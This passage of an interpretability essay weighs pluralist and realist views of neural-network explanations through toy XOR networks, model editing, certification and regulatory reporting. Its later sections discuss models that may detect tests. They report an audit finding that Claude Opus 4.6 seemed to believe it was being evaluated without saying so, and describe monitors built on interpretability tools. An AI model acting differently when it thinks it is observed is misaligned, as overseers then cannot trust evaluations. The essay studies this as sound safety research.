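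Pluralists think that several explanations can be correct at once, usually because they answer different questions or simplify the world in different ways. This idea is familiar in the philosophy of science, but it doesn't cover the competing explanations that Méloux and colleagues found, because their study held both the question and the kind of simplification fixed. A pluralist who wants to keep both Alice's and Bob's explanations has to show that each is useful for something the other isn't.

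Méloux and colleagues also suggest that the wish for a single explanation is partly psychological. People like coherent accounts, and many want a definite conclusion. These preferences may explain why researchers expect a single explanation, but they are not evidence that a network has only one.

### An explanation inside the network

Realists think there is something definite for researchers to find. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, defend the Explanatory View Hypothesis, that neural networks contain implicit explanations which people can extract and understand. They argue that a network that generalises well to new inputs must have learned some regularity in its training data, and so must contain a structure that captures it. They call the idealised account of the network's behaviour in terms of that structure its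 ur-explanation.

This gives realists a reason to reject some explanations that get every answer right. A lookup table can give the same sums modulo 59 as a trained network, so it is behaviourally faithful. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also require explanatory faithfulness: the explanation's intermediate steps must match the network's activations layer by layer. The table fails this second requirement because it has no intermediate steps.

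It is less clear that realism implies uniqueness. A footnote in the paper is meant to direct readers to an argument that the ur-explanation is unique, but its cross-reference was published as two question marks. The definition of explanatory faithfulness doesn't establish uniqueness either. Alice's variables (n₁ − n₃ and n₂ − n₃) and Bob's (n₁ + n₂ − n₃ and 1 − n₃) both match the hidden layer exactly, so both explanations are faithful unless someone adds a rule about which combinations of neurons are allowed.

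Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the best explanation depends on who needs it. Someone who wants to steer a model can often use a cruder explanation than someone who has to guarantee its performance. Explanations also depend on researchers' theories. For example, anyone who uses a sparse autoencoder has already assumed that features are sparse and linear. Realists can accept all this, because different explanations of one model can all be accurate, just as a cycling map and an underground map of the same city can.

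Realists and pragmatists also value explanatory virtues such as simplicity for different reasons. To a pragmatist, a simple explanation is just easier to use, whereas a realist hopes it is also more likely to be true. That may not hold for a particular network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that some models memorise answers or rely on a collection of faulty rules of thumb, and an accurate explanation of such a model would be long and untidy.

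### Rival theories or two forms of one theory?

When evidence can't decide between theories, scientists say it leaves the choice of theory underdetermined. Méloux and colleagues give the example of classical mechanics, which has a Lagrangian and a Hamiltonian form. They say the two forms posit different underlying entities but predict the same experimental results.

A mass m on a spring of stiffness k shows how this works. The Lagrangian form describes the mass by its position x and velocity v, and uses the kinetic energy minus the potential energy:

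L = ½mv² − ½kx²

Its rule of motion is that ∂L/∂v changes at the rate ∂L/∂x. Here ∂L/∂v is mv and ∂L/∂x is −kx, so the mass times its acceleration equals −kx.

The Hamiltonian form replaces velocity with momentum p and uses the total energy:

H = p²/2m + ½kx²

In the Hamiltonian description, position changes at the rate ∂H/∂p = p/m, and momentum changes at the rate −∂H/∂x = −kx. By the first equation, p is m times the velocity. Substituting this into the second shows again that mass times acceleration is −kx.

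Because p = mv, you can work out the momentum from the velocity, and vice versa. Translating between them preserves every prediction, including what happens if someone pushes the mass, so it is natural to see one theory in two forms, though some philosophers of physics think the two forms attribute different basic structure to the world. The translation also works only if velocity can be recovered from momentum, which isn't possible in some more unusual systems.

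The competing claims about absolute velocity, by contrast, contradict each other. Newton believed in absolute space, but his laws predict the same observations whether the solar system as a whole is at rest in that space or drifting through it at a steady 10 kilometres a second. Physicists eventually stopped asking which claim was true and gave up absolute velocity.

Alice and Bob's disagreement partly resembles both cases. Their algorithms are not translations of each other, because Alice's variables have the same values on (0, 0) and (1, 1) and Bob's don't. But suppose Alice also records n₃ and Bob records n₁. Bob's first variable is then the sum of Alice's two variables and n₃, and his second is 1 − n₃. Alice's variables can be computed from Bob's and n₁ in the same way. These full descriptions are therefore equivalent, like the two forms of mechanics.

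A realist could conclude that the network's explanation is whatever the two full descriptions share, and that the claim "the output neuron is really an OR gate" can be dropped, just as absolute velocity can. In this network, the descriptions share the sum n₁ + n₂ − 2n₃ and the way each neuron responds to the inputs. This shared account is accurate, but it isn't the readable diagram that Alice and Bob wanted.

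Other disagreements between explanations are more like ordinary scientific disputes. If a component matters according to one proposed circuit but not another, a further intervention may show that one of them is wrong.

### Editing and prediction

Suppose someone wants to change Alice and Bob's network so that it computes OR instead of XOR. Using Bob's explanation, they can hold his second variable, NOT (a AND b), at 1, which leaves a OR b. In the network, this means changing the outgoing weight of n₃ from −2 to −1. Alice's explanation doesn't suggest this edit, because holding either of her variables at 0 or 1 never produces OR. But if they want the network to compute a AND NOT b, they can hold Alice's second variable at 0, while holding either of Bob's variables at 0 or 1 never produces that function.

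| Variable held fixed | At 0, the network computes | At 1, the network computes |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's first, a AND NOT b | NOT a AND b | Always 1 |
| Alice's second, NOT a AND b | a AND NOT b | Always 1 |
| Bob's first, a OR b | Always 0 | NOT (a AND b) |
| Bob's second, NOT (a AND b) | Always 0 | a OR b |

This is a good case for pluralism. The explanations suggest different edits, each edit works as predicted, and an editor can check the result by running four inputs. Different methods also seem to give similar control over language models. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) steered open-weight models with the outputs of individual neurons about as well as with trained methods.

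The choice between Alice's and Bob's explanations may not matter for predicting failures. If n₃ gets stuck at 0, Alice's variables become copies of a and b, so she expects the network to compute a OR b. Bob's second variable is now always 1, so he expects the same. Both predict that the network will be wrong only on (1, 1), and both would tell the owner to repair n₃.

Explanations that agree on familiar inputs can still lead to different actions on new ones. The earlier XOR network computes h₁ = max(0, a + b) and h₂ = max(0, a + b − 1), then outputs h₁ − 2h₂. One explanation is the OR/AND formula, which passed every interchange intervention. Another is that the network adds its inputs and checks whether the total, s, is near 1. The output is s when s is between 0 and 1, and s − 2(s − 1) = 2 − s when s is above 1, so its answer is 1 when s is between 0.5 and 1.5. Both explanations are right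 about all four ordinary inputs.

Now suppose a sensor sometimes sends 10 instead of 1. Someone who thinks in logic gates may treat 10 as "on", expect (0, 10) to give 1, and leave the inputs as they are. Someone who thinks in totals will expect 0 and cap the inputs at 1. The network outputs 10 − 2 × 9 = −8, which counts as a 0, so the inputs do need a cap.

These explanations are not incompatible in Méloux and colleagues' sense, because the second contains more detail. The serious mistake here, which one extra run would have revealed, comes from using a valid explanation outside its tested range. It could happen even if researchers had agreed on a single logic-gate explanation.

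### Certifying that a mechanism is absent

A certifier who wants to show that a model lacks a harmful mechanism has a harder task, because one explanation without the mechanism is not enough. For example, one valid explanation might be an algorithm that answers questions, while another might be an algorithm that first checks whether it is being tested and then gives the same answers either way. That check would worry a certifier, who might suspect that later training could make the answers depend on it.

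If a network contained every algorithm that some alignment map could match to it, every network that met the conditions of Sutter and colleagues' theorem would contain this check. None of them could be certified free of it. This permissive view of implementation is therefore useless for certification, even if it is philosophically right. A certifier could allow only linear maps, but a pass would then mean only that the search had found no mechanism that a linear map could match to the network.

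Experiments on unlearning show a more practical danger. Unlearning methods train a model to forget a hazardous subject, and a low score on questions about that subject suggests that they worked. Shone and Dunlap examined public models trained to forget cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and examining the models' neurons helped to show how. Someone who relied on the scores alone could have wrongly certified that the knowledge was gone.

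Certification doesn't strictly require a unique explanation. Either of two differently worded accounts would be enough if each covered every route to the harmful behaviour. But the certifier can't accept an account that leaves any route unexamined, however well it reproduces the model's ordinary answers.

### Reporting to a regulator

Suppose a bank's network approves a loan if either of two neurons is on. One neuron detects a high income and the other a favoured postcode. In the bank's test data, every applicant with a high income also has a favoured postcode, and nobody else does. If the bank tests a circuit by setting everything outside it to zero, either neuron alone reproduces every decision on this data.

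A regulator may approve the system if the bank submits the income explanation, but may order the bank to stop using location if it submits the postcode explanation. Both circuits pass the same test, and a bank that knew about both would have an obvious reason to submit the income explanation.

An intervention shows what is missing, as it did in the network that computes A OR B. Turning on the postcode neuron for an applicant with a low income changes the decision to an approval, so the regulator needs to know about both neurons.

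The loan network is artificial, but defensible choices of method also led to conflicting statements about GPT-2 Small. A pragmatist might say the regulator should specify what the explanation is for. That would help here, because a rule against using postcodes would require the bank to test whether changing them affects decisions. It wouldn't be enough if the bank could still choose which valid explanation to submit. The bank could report only what all the explanations it found have in common, or list the conflicting ones and say which tests it ran to distinguish them.

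A useful report on Alice and Bob's network could state that n₃ prevents a positive answer when both inputs are on, and that without n₃ the network computes OR. Alice and Bob would both agree with this, and a regulator probably wouldn't care what kind of gate the output neuron is.

### What research teams are doing

Leading interpretability teams have been moving towards uses like these. Google DeepMind's team said in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to what it calls pragmatic interpretability. This means choosing problems that matter for the safe development of advanced AI and measuring progress on them with experiments.

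Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change on 3 December 2026. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team's main long-term aim had been to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Over the previous year, it had moved towards work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It is also studying models at several levels of abstraction, which a pluralist would welcome.

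Lindsey gives practical reasons for the change. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, and safety teams already need help investigating misbehaviour. They also worry that models' written reasoning will become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. These reasons would apply even if every model had exactly one correct explanation.

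The new tools don't guarantee a unique explanation either. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one module to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. The training rewards accurate reconstruction but doesn't explicitly reward descriptions for being faithful or easy to interpret. Two different descriptions could therefore score equally well if the second module could reconstruct the activation equally accurately from each.

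The method was still useful in a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. It revealed cases where the model seemed to believe it was being evaluated but its output didn't mention this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked these findings with independent methods, which is sensible because the method's training objective doesn't ensure that its explanations are correct. Lindsey's team now runs monitors based on such tools, but doesn't consider them reliable enough as a primary line of defence.

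In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott had already argued against seeking a complete mechanistic understanding. Their main objection is also complexity. A leading model's weights occupy terabytes, and they doubt that anyone could reduce its behaviour to a paragraph of less than a kilobyte, about a billion times smaller. A shorter account would also tend to leave out edge cases, where the risks often lie. They add that the field has a poor record. In one study of the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, researchers spent months identifying components for one task, but these components performed worse when the task's format changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend studying patterns of activity across many neurons instead.

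Their objection could be right even if explanations were unique, since the one correct explanation might be too long for anyone to read. The two problems can still be connected. If every readable explanation omits some edge cases, two explanations may omit different ones and lead readers to conflicting conclusions about the cases that matter most.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that people might be unable to understand a model's concepts, but they conjecture, without trying to prove it, that people can understand most of what matters in a network's behaviour. Cammarata is more confident, and argues that a network's own mechanisms are already its legible building blocks. But Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center replied that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the leading models, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which cites a report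 in *MIT Technology Review*.
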